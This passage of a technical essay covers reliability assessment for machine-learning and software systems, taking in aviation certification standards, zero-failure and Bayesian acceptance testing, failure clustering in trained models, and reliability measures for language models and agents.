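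Another of Khlaaf's arguments weakens the process-based alternative just as much. Rigorous development works for ordinary software because developers determine what the program does when they design and write it. The developers of a learned model decide how it learns but not what it learns, so a team could follow every step of an excellent process and still produce a detector that fails in snow. Khlaaf adds that many of the usual ways of gaining confidence, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not carry over to such models.

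Daniels and Tudor trust *formal methods*, which use mathematical proof to show that a program satisfies its requirements. They also cite the record of aviation's process-based standards. Some 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and they report that in nearly 30 years no loss of an aircraft in passenger service had been attributed to software that followed DO-178B or DO-178C but failed to implement its requirements. This impressive record is a count of failures in service, so the best evidence for the process is statistical, though it concerns a whole class of programs rather than any single one. A proof also needs a precise statement of what the program must do. Nobody can write a formula specifying which arrangements of pixels show a No Entry sign, so formal methods are least useful for the kind of task developers most want to give to machine learning.

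Ladkin makes the stronger argument on the principle, that a systematic failure can have a rate as long as the claim names the conditions of use. Daniels and Tudor are more persuasive about practice, where people do quote such rates without checking the conditions. Ladkin agrees with them that an engineer cannot simply look up a number of failure-free runs in IEC 61508 and assume it applies.

### The same dispute about trained models

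Engineers conventionally can leave software out of a fault tree because they presume that a rigorous process has removed nearly all the dangerous faults. Some reliability theorists quantify this presumption as the probability that a program is perfect. Pai's network can't be treated this way, because it may miss up to 10% of images and still be acceptable. It is known before release to make mistakes, so leaving it out of the fault tree would mean entering a failure probability of zero for a component that certainly fails.

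In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) asked the System Safety mailing list, a forum for safety engineers, whether a machine learning model has failure modes and failure rates at all. He reported that the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning had split over the question, as engineers had over conventional software. He also thought that EASA was contradicting itself, because its concept paper accepted both notions for learned models after the agency had denied them for software. Four years earlier on the same list, Jones (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, had remarked that learned models "are essentially programs" and that programs do not always behave as people expect. If learned models are only programs, the old rule should apply to them unchanged.

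EASA's concept paper does treat the two differently. EASA asks developers to choose performance measures from which they can estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode, and if the safety assessment is quantitative, the estimate must be conservative. In one suggested method, developers take the model's error on the development data, work out how much worse it could do on new data (the *generalisation gap*), and add the two figures. A network that missed 7% of its development images and had a gap of at most 2 percentage points would enter the safety assessment at 9%, just within Pai's limit for images. Developers then calculate how later processing, such as a voting rule, changes the probability of failure.

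EASA warns that these errors are averages, so it also wants developers to find the operating conditions in which errors are concentrated and, if they install duplicate components, to check that the duplicates do not make the same mistakes. It concedes in a footnote that linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

Pai's charge of inconsistency is fair in theory. EASA justifies the special treatment partly by the "statistical nature" of machine learning, but a trained network with fixed parameters is as repeatable as any other program, and the urn argument applies equally to both. Treating them differently is still reasonable in practice, because a learned model comes with a measured error that it would be odd to ignore, whereas developers release ordinary software believing that it has few serious faults left.

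The German safety engineers Braband and Schäbe had already suggested, in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that a model's errors should use up part of the allowance for dangerous random failures. Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by whether one measurement is below or above a threshold. At SIL 1 the system may fail on at most 10% of demands. They allot 5% to the hardware and 5% to the algorithm. Of the algorithm's 5%, 2.5% covers wrong classifications and 2.5% covers the risk that the developers have misjudged the model's parameters, which they can only estimate from a sample.

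An example shows why the second reserve matters. Suppose the measurements of "left" objects follow a bell curve, and the developers place the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the average. If their estimate of the spread is correct, about 2.5% of "left" objects will land on the wrong side. If the true spread is 20% larger, about 5.1% will, and wrong classifications alone will exceed the algorithm's entire share. Braband and Schäbe guard against this by using pessimistic values for the average and the spread.

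Their proposal usefully makes the hardware and the model share one failure budget, so a developer with a poor model has to buy better hardware or give up the claim. Pai's fault tree similarly reserves a tenth of the total for missed signs. But Braband and Schäbe describe the model's errors as random behaviour of the software, which is misleading for a fixed classifier. Adding the failure probabilities of the hardware and the model still works, because the system fails if either does. But it is wrong to multiply the failure probabilities of two copies of the model, because both copies will be wrong on the same demands.

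The example also depends on knowing that the measurements follow a bell curve, so the two engineers call it academic. They leave justifying such an assumption for real data, even two-dimensional data, as a research challenge. Until someone does, they see two easy ways to use AI. The model can be limited to tasks that don't affect safety, or a simple conventional system with the required SIL can check its decisions and block the dangerous ones.

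IEC 61508 is of little help here. Its software part lists artificial intelligence as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. But Braband and Schäbe point out that this entry concerns AI that corrects faults while a system is running, so it hardly applies to a trained model that performs the safety function itself.

### What the rules ask for now

The standard that prompted Pai's question is still unfinished. Its American publisher, SAE International, calls it ARP6983, and its European publisher, EUROCAE, calls it ED-324. They were aiming for June 2026, but the first SAE ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's web page for its working group, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

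The draft asks for both a process and numbers. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, describes objectives for each stage of development that vary with the effect of a failure. Developers must also derive performance requirements from the system the model will work in. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so each project needs its own figures. But the same slide describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. The presentation thus includes both sides of the old dispute without quite settling it. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error, which is not what the word means for ordinary software.

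In Europe, EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025, a proposal for general rules on trustworthy AI in aviation that it presents as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists its main subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and says a second proposal, expected in 2026, will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, applicants must first assess the risks from both traditional failure modes and hazards specific to AI, and safety-related systems may not keep learning in service. These requirements concern process, and neither account mentions a numerical failure limit. American and European policies differ for now, though Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) regard them as complementary in *Finding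 Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

Outside aviation, ISO/PAS 8800 has covered AI in road vehicles since December 2024. It mainly describes a process in which developers derive safety requirements for the AI system and argue from evidence that they have met them. Developers may set their own numerical targets, but the document sets no common failure rate for all cars. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI in safety functions more generally. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI techniques by how well existing safety standards can cover them. That report also deals with process and sets no failure limits.

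The most immediate restriction on the sign detector is a limit on severity. EASA's concept paper initially excludes learned components at levels A and B, and the first issue of ED-324 will also go no higher than level C. The cockpit warning is within that limit, but the version that supports taxiing without a pilot is not, so for now neither document gives its developers a route to approval, however low a failure rate they can demonstrate.

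## How testing shows that a target has been met

A tester can check Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 directly by running the detector on a set number of signs under real operating conditions and counting the misses. This is an *acceptance test*, run to decide whether a system meets its target. Zhao distinguishes it from debug testing, in which testers choose hard or suspicious cases to find faults. Zhao compares acceptance testing to a driving exam and debug testing to driving practice.

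The number of faults that debug testing finds does not show whether a system meets its target. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

### The zero-failure test

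The simplest acceptance test passes a system only if it never fails. Let p be the limit, which is 0.0002 for the sign detector. A detector whose true failure probability is exactly p gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse detector has a smaller chance. The tester picks n so that this chance is at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

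(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 demands without a failure. The last column of the table shows how allowing a single failure increases the number of demands needed.

| Limit | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | At most one failure, 95% |
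|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 2 in 10,000 (runway signs) | 14,978 | 23,024 | 23,718 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a rule of thumb for the same calculation, which is to divide 3 by the limit for 95% confidence, or 4.6 by the limit for 99%. At 95% confidence, a protective function at SIL 2 therefore needs at least about 300 failure-free demands, and one at SIL 4 about 30,000. The sign detector's 14,978 is feasible, since ten aircraft each making 3 flights a day and passing 2 signs per flight would pass that many in about 250 days.

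Suppose the detector misses one sign on the way. Its observed rate is then 0.67 in 10,000, a third of the limit, but it has failed the zero-failure test. A tester who is willing to accept one failure needs an n for which the chance of seeing none or one is small enough:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

This raises the number of signs from 14,978 to 23,718. The tester has to choose between the two plans before starting. If the tester plans for 14,978 signs, sees one miss and then continues to 23,718, a detector exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

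### Two ways to be wrong

An acceptance test can pass a bad system or fail a good one. The 95% confidence level limits only the chance of passing a bad one. The next table shows how often detectors of different quality would pass each of the two tests for the runway-sign limit.

| True misses per 10,000 signs | Passes with no failure in 14,978 | Passes with at most one in 23,718 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
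| 2 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 22% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 92% |

By Pai's arithmetic, a network that misses 10% of images independently gives a detector that misses about 0.5 signs in 10,000. That detector is four times better than required, yet the zero-failure test would still reject it more often than not. The longer test rejects fewer good detectors but needs 58% more signs. A developer who wants a reasonable chance of passing should therefore aim for a miss rate well below the limit. If a detector fails the test, the evidence does not support the claim, but the detector may still be good.

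### From demands to hours

A system that works continuously has a failure rate instead of a PFD, but its program usually reads new inputs at a steady pace. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this to convert one kind of limit into the other. If a program reads its inputs K times an hour and fails on each reading with probability p, then

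P(failure within t hours) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − exp(−K · p · t)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and K · p is the failure rate per hour, usually written λ. One of their examples is a program that reads its inputs 10 times a second and is allowed to fail on at most one 10-hour flight in a billion. The probability of failure per reading must then be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The zero-failure test carries over directly. A system at the limit survives T hours with probability exp(−λT), so the tester needs

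T ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that a system's hourly failure rate is below a limit, testers need about 3 divided by that limit in failure-free hours. The indicative European criterion for automated driving is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. That would take 1,500 vehicles, each driving 12 hours a day, about four and a half years.

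### The billion-hour problem

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, would require 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or 10,000 computers running side by side about 34 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument in 1993 for a target ten times as strict, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure per 10-hour flight. A system exactly at that target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

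A verdict based on that first failure would also be unreliable. If the test has only a 5% chance of rejecting a system that meets the target, it has a more than 50% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. Reducing the chance of wrongly accepting the worse system to about 1% requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli considered the obvious ways to avoid impractically long tests. Developers can repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one NASA experiment, a program's failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Developers could also have several separately written programs vote on each output, but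 this only helps if the programs rarely fail together, and showing this takes as much testing as the original problem.

Testing faster than real time is more promising. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that gets one input a month could be tested against a target of 10⁻⁹ per 10 hours in about 16 days. Butler and Finelli saw little use for this in flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second. They added that programs with rare inputs tend to need more time to process each one, and that somebody has to check every answer. The sign detector suits this method better because its target is far looser and the 12 images in each approach cover only 1.2 seconds. One computer could replay 14,978 recorded approaches in about five hours, although collecting and labelling them would take much longer.

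Littlewood and Strigini published a companion argument in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered what an observer should expect of a program that has run for T hours without failing, when the observer knows nothing else about it. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the outset, the chance that the program survives another t hours is

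T / (T + t)

A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure. It must run for about a billion hours without failure before its chance of failing in the next hour falls to one in a billion. This version of the argument holds for any test plan. Butler and Finelli thought that engineers would have to relax their requirements or stop trying to measure such reliability by experiment, and liked neither option. Civil aviation took the second option for software, which is why it relies on development assurance levels.

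Driving is a less extreme case, because people crash much more often than airliners do. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from a US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

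Commercial fleets have made that distance much easier to reach. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had reported about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. But the claim also depends on the number of deaths. A single death breaks the zero-failure record, so somebody must decide whether to count a fatal crash in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. The human average counts every death, regardless of fault. It also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is a poor comparison for a fleet that drives mostly in cities.

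### What earlier evidence can add

The chance that a system meets its target depends on what was known before the test as well as on the result. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the system meets its target, but the zero-failure test does not establish this by itself. Suppose developers submit 1,000 detectors, of which 10 miss 0.2 signs in 10,000 and 990 miss slightly more than the target allows. About 7 of the 10 and 50 of the 990 will pass, so a detector that has passed still probably does not meet the target.

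Bayesian inference uses that earlier knowledge. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a distribution that assigns a plausibility to each possible failure probability before the test. After n demands without failure, the assessor multiplies the plausibility of each value q by (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that failure probability would handle all n demands correctly. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the *posterior*.

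If the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the sign detector must handle 14,977 demands without failure to reach a 95% posterior probability of meeting its limit, one fewer than in the zero-failure test. An assessor whose earlier evidence is equivalent to 4,999 failure-free demands starts out 63% sure that the detector meets its limit and needs only 9,978 more.

Most people don't know enough to justify a full prior, which is a complete curve over every possible failure probability. An engineer may still be able to defend a partial statement, such as "I am 50% sure that this detector is at least ten times better than required". *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood helped to develop, requires only the partial statement. The assessor uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the lowest confidence in the claim.

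Let θ be the engineer's confidence that the failure probability is no higher than some small value ε. In the worst case, the favourable share θ sits exactly at ε, and the remaining 1 − θ sits just above the limit p, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n demands without failure, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

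For the sign detector, p is 0.0002 and ε is 0.00002. With θ at 50%, the test needs 16,357 signs. A detector with a failure rate of ε would have a 72% chance of handling them all without a failure, and one just above the limit would have a 3.8% chance. Since the two started at even odds, a pass makes the odds 72 to 3.8, or about 19 to 1, in favor of ε, which is a probability of 95%.

| Confidence before the test that the detector is ten times better than required | Failure-free signs needed for 95% |
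|---|---|
| 10% | 28,562 |
| 50% | 16,357 |
| 90% | 4,151 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the standard objection most clearly, because an assessor who is confident enough beforehand needs no test at all. Even at 90%, the prior replaces nearly three quarters of the evidence that the zero-failure test would require. A developer could therefore get an easy test by finding an optimistic expert.

The method at least records the opinion as one number that others can challenge. It can also make the test harder. At 50%, the detector has to be tested on more signs than under the ordinary zero-failure test, because the worst-case prior puts all the doubt just above the limit. The source of the number matters, because a company with a long record of similar products has something to base it on, while the developers of a new kind of neural network usually have very little.

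Prior confidence in a program does not make the billion-hour target practical to test either. Even if engineers were 90% sure that a program was perfect, they would need to see it run for about 750 million hours without failure to be 95% confident that it met the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. That is a quarter of the original figure but still impractical.

### A complete trial of a learned system

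IDx-DR is an early example from medicine of a learned system tested in a pass-or-fail trial with thresholds set in advance. It examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published the pivotal trial in 2018, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system that year.

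The trial enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites, where staff without specialist training took the photographs. The oracle was an independent reading centre, whose graders used more detailed images than the system received. The trial set separate thresholds for *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the system clears.

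| Measure | Preset threshold | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

These results come from the 819 participants with complete data, of whom 198 had the disease. Sensitivity and specificity both exceeded their thresholds, so the system passed. But the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the data do not rule out a true value below the 85% threshold. If the rule had required the lower end of the interval to exceed the threshold, only specificity would have passed. The interval for sensitivity is wide because, although the trial enrolled 900 people, the analysis included only 198 in whom the system could miss the disease.

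The FDA's authorisation created a device class whose requirements apply to later products. Manufacturers must report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals and test the device under its anticipated conditions of use. They must also justify treating several samples from one patient as independent. The requirements set no minimum sensitivity for the class, so each manufacturer and the FDA still have to decide what counts as good enough.

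### Applying the method to language models

Zhao gives a hypothetical example of what a comparable test of a language model could look like. A customer-support chatbot passes if the upper 95% bound on its rate of serious failures per billing dispute is below 2.5%. Each demand is a whole conversation, which ends with an answer, a referral to a person, the customer giving up, or a turn limit. A serious failure is materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is resolved.

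The chatbot would pass with no serious failures in 119 conversations, by the zero-failure formula, or with at most one in 188. In Zhao's example, the estimated failure probability is 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%, figures that twelve serious failures in 667 conversations would give. The chatbot does not pass, because the bound is above the 2.5% limit even though the estimate is below it. Zhao stresses that this does not prove the chatbot's true failure rate is too high. If the same 1.8% estimate had come from 1,500 conversations, the bound would have been just below 2.5% and the chatbot would have passed.

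A chatbot can meet the target and still be likely to fail over a long run of disputes. At exactly the 2.5% limit, it has a 92% chance of at least one serious failure in its next 100 disputes. Users who rely on many answers in a row may therefore care more about how long the chatbot can go without failing. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing. A model that gets 87% of tasks right will complete ten in a row about a quarter of the time.

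The HIP-LLM method groups tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into narrower types. Results on one type of task inform the estimate for related types, which helps where there are few tests. The assessor then weights each type by how often it occurs in use. The assessor also gives priors as ranges. They might say that a model probably gets between 80% and 90% of reasoning tasks right, and that this belief should carry as much weight as 30 to 100 observations. HIP-LLM calculates results across the whole range and reports a band instead of a single curve, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the prior.

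Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used the method on four language models, all now superseded. In one experiment, they changed only the task mix. The reasoning tasks came from two reading tests, BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Weighting these scores by the three mixes in the experiment gives the following shares of correct answers.

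| Share of tasks from RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

Suppose a buyer will tolerate at most 15% wrong answers. On these averages alone, both models are acceptable with the first mix, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is acceptable with the second. With the third, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets 15.4% wrong, just over the limit, and GPT-4o gets 41% wrong. HIP-LLM's bands shift in the same way, by a lot for GPT-4o and only slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model with even performance is therefore easier to approve when nobody can describe precisely how it will be used.

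The three task mixes are invented. The middle one reflects the sizes of the two test collections, and the researchers do not suggest that anyone uses a chatbot in those proportions. The article is also inconsistent about individual models. Its discussion ranks GPT-4o second on RACE-H, but its table of scores puts GPT-4o last by a wide margin. This inconsistency makes the rankings less reliable, but it does not change the effect of the task mix, which follows from simple weighting.

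### What every pass assumes

More tests make an estimate more precise, but, as Zhao notes, they do not correct an unrepresentative task mix, a biased judge or a mistaken assumption of independence. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance because developers often wanted to "put in the numbers" from past operation and declare their software good enough for a certain SIL. Their typical client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. The formula requires only 30 million hours for 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood would still reject the claim, because the logged hours are evidence only if the test demands represent future use, the results are independent, the oracle is correct and the system stays the same.

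Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future mix of inputs must be identical to the tested one, because a single new input can matter. For example, some software has a maintenance mode that engineers open with a special combination of inputs. Past records won't normally include that combination, since nobody regards maintenance as ordinary use. If the new application occasionally produces it, the software will enter maintenance mode and stop doing its job.

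Tests do not have to match future demands exactly to support a useful claim, as long as somebody can limit the difference. If at most 1 in 10,000 future demands is of a kind that the tests left out, those demands can add at most 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability. For the sign detector, that is already half the limit. Test questions that also appeared in a language model's training data cause a similar problem, because good results on them are weak evidence of good results on new questions.

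Test results are not independent when one demand affects the next. The client's operating system runs from start-up to shutdown, and anything that happens during a run can affect its later behaviour. Each long run therefore counts as one trial, and no two are alike. Restarting does not always help, because Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoided carry-over between tasks by sending each one as a separate request with no conversation history. That is reasonable for isolated questions, but not for an assistant that remembers its users. Even without memory, results can be related because the inputs are related, as with 12 images of the same sign. Such results provide less information than the same number of independent results.

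The formulas also assume that the oracle detects every failure. If reviewers notice a random 80% of missed signs, the zero-failure test needs 18,722 signs instead of 14,978. If they always overlook one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it. This is a serious problem for language models, whose wrong answers can sound convincing. Zhao cites an experiment in which people checking such answers overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. Using another language model as the judge introduces other biases, including a preference for longer answers and for answers like its own.

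Finally, a pass applies only to the version that was tested. If an airline retrains its sign detector after the 14,978th sign, it has to test the new network from the start, unless somebody can show that the old results still apply. Waymo's miles have the same problem, because the company has changed its software many times while accumulating them. For a chatbot, Zhao counts the model, its instructions, the documents it can search, its filters and the routing of requests as parts of the tested system. A company can change any of these without changing the product's name, so Zhao proposes that each pass come with a record of the exact configuration, a review date and the changes that require a new assessment.

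## How the errors of learned systems cluster

The zero-failure test is easiest to justify when failures are scattered randomly across demands, but a trained network's failures tend to cluster on similar inputs. If a sign detector misses a sign half covered in snow, it will probably miss the next one too. A *failure region* is a set of related inputs on which a system fails consistently. Ordinary training can produce failure regions even when the developers follow their process perfectly.

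### How training leaves weak spots

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The usual objective is the average over all N training images:

L = (1/N) Σ loss(image i)

Each image has the same weight in the average loss, so a weather condition counts only in proportion to its share of the images. Suppose 97% of the images show ordinary conditions and 1% show snow, and an adjustment to the detector lowers the loss by 0.1 on each ordinary image but raises it by 5 on each snowy one. The ordinary images would lower the average by 0.097 and the snowy ones would raise it by 0.05, for a net drop of 0.047. Training would therefore favour the adjustment even though it makes the detector much worse in snow.

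A large network can often avoid this trade-off by fitting both kinds of image, but it still has little to learn from when data are sparse. A collection of 100,000 images might include 200 of signs in fog at dusk, all from one airport on one evening. The network could fit all 200 perfectly and still fail on the next foggy evening, because the images show only one density of fog and one set of lights.

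Another cause is a feature that predicts the label only in the training set. Suppose a strip of yellow paint runs beside every No Entry sign, and nowhere else, at the airports where the team collected images. The paint predicts the label as well as the sign does, so a network can reach the same training loss by relying on either. A network that relies on the paint will miss sign after sign at an airport without the paint. Test images from the original airports would not reveal the problem, since they contain the paint too.

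These failures spread over whole groups of inputs because a network usually gives similar outputs for similar images, though an attacker can sometimes flip an answer by changing a few pixels. Images taken during one approach to a sign share the same fog and missing paint, so either one can make the network misread them all.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A label often covers several groups that nobody has recorded separately. "Sign present" applies to both clean and snowy signs, so a test that uses only this label produces a single score for both. In 2020 the radiologist Oakden-Rayner and three colleagues called this problem *hidden stratification* and showed it in medical imaging. Their networks are now outdated, but their chest X-ray example is still one of the clearest.

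The network's task was to detect a pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" came from patients who already had a drain. A drain shows up as a conspicuous line, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint, so a network can do well on these X-rays by finding the drain.

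Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored the network by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) above a random one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. The network scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and only 0.77 for those without. This means it ranked the X-ray with a pneumothorax below the other one 6% of the time in the first group and 23% of the time in the second. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, because doctors may not have noticed their collapsed lung yet.

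The original data set had no label for drains, so someone with medical training had to review the images and record which ones showed drains before anyone could calculate the 0.77. A hospital that used the network to screen new patients would have seen mostly the harder group.

### Easy questions that language models got wrong

Language models also have weak spots, but a test can reveal them only if its answer key is correct. Developers usually retire a benchmark once models get 90% to 95% of it right, because they believe bad questions explain most of the remaining errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tested this belief in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025).

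They took 3,662 questions from 15 old benchmarks in mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and pictures. They gave the text questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They relabelled all the picture questions themselves. They threw out 662 questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to answer, more than half of them about pictures, and corrected 26 wrong answers in the text sets. They call the remaining 3,000 questions *platinum benchmarks*, on which a perfect score should be possible.

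Faults in the benchmark account for most of the recorded model errors on some benchmarks but few on others. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, cleaning the benchmark reduced the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9. On high-school mathematics it only reduced them from 20.5 to 19.5, so nearly all of those errors were real. Among 300 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, 27 (9%) had a fault, which is too many for checking a 1% limit on failures.

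Vendrow and colleagues then tested 24 models that were current in January 2025. The table gives the errors of four of them on the text questions. The questions in the Winograd test are about what a pronoun refers to, for example whether "it" means the pen or the coffee.

| Model | High-school maths (268 questions) | SQuAD 2.0 (164) | Winograd (195) | Other 11 text sets (2,125) | All (2,752) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
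| o1, high effort | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 21 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 39 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2 | 35 | 14 | 11 | 62 |
| Mistral Small | 62 | 21 | 39 | 153 | 275 |

OpenAI's o1 made 10 of its 13 errors on two tests that contain only 13% of the questions. More than half of o3-mini's errors were on SQuAD 2.0, where it got about one question in five wrong, but it made almost no errors in mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, doing better on SQuAD 2.0 than in mathematics.

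Vendrow and colleagues also found narrower failure regions by reading the models' reasoning, and they generated more questions of the same form to confirm them. When a question named two events and asked which happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small chose the *first* event more than 85% of the time. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out the order correctly and then gave the wrong event. Other models had no difficulty with these questions.

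The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up after a division that left no remainder. When asked how many 6-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students, it correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded up to 738. It made this error more often when the answer had few divisors, and about 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number. A tester would be unlikely to sort arithmetic questions by how many divisors their answers have, so an ordinary breakdown by topic would not have revealed the pattern.

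These counts describe models that have since had several successors, so they do not show how 2026 models would do on the same questions. The sets are also small, and a model that made no errors on the smallest set, of 100 questions, could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. The counts also do not show whether a model would get the same question wrong again.

### Running the same task again

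Repeating each task shows whether failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. Suppose an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a booking database, succeeds in 90% of runs. If every task has the same 10% chance of failure and the runs are independent, the agent will fail a randomly chosen task twice in a row 1% of the time. If it always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, it will do so 10% of the time.

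Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a score for *outcome consistency*:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails adds 1 to the sum, and one that succeeds half the time adds 0. If every task succeeds in 90% of runs, each adds (1.8 − 1)², so C is 0.64. If the agent always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest, C is 1.

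The lowest possible score depends on average accuracy, so two agents with different accuracies are hard to compare by C alone. A small calculation removes this effect. Let a be the average success rate. The variation in outcomes splits into differences between tasks and differences between runs of one task, and the share that comes from differences between tasks is

systematic share = 1 − (1 − C) / [4a(1 − a)]

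| Agent with 90% average success | C | Systematic share | Two failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task fails 10% of the time | 0.64 | 0% | 1% |
| A fifth of the tasks fail half the time | 0.80 | 44% | 5% |
| A tenth of the tasks always fail | 1 | 100% | 10% |

These figures assume many runs of each task. With only five runs, many tasks succeed all five times by luck, which raises C. An agent whose failures are independent would then score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, so a tester could mistake chance for clustering.

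For a fixed image classifier, repeating an identical input always gives a C of 1, whether or not its errors cluster. So the tester has to vary the input slightly, for example by photographing the same sign from several distances.

AI agents' failures cluster on particular tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has published thousands of repeated runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

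### When consistency helps

An agent that fails every task every time also has an outcome consistency of 1, so readers need the accuracy as well to interpret the score. If the tasks represent real use, the two extreme agents in the table have the same PFD and would both meet or both miss any PFD target, but they differ in what the operator can do about their failures.

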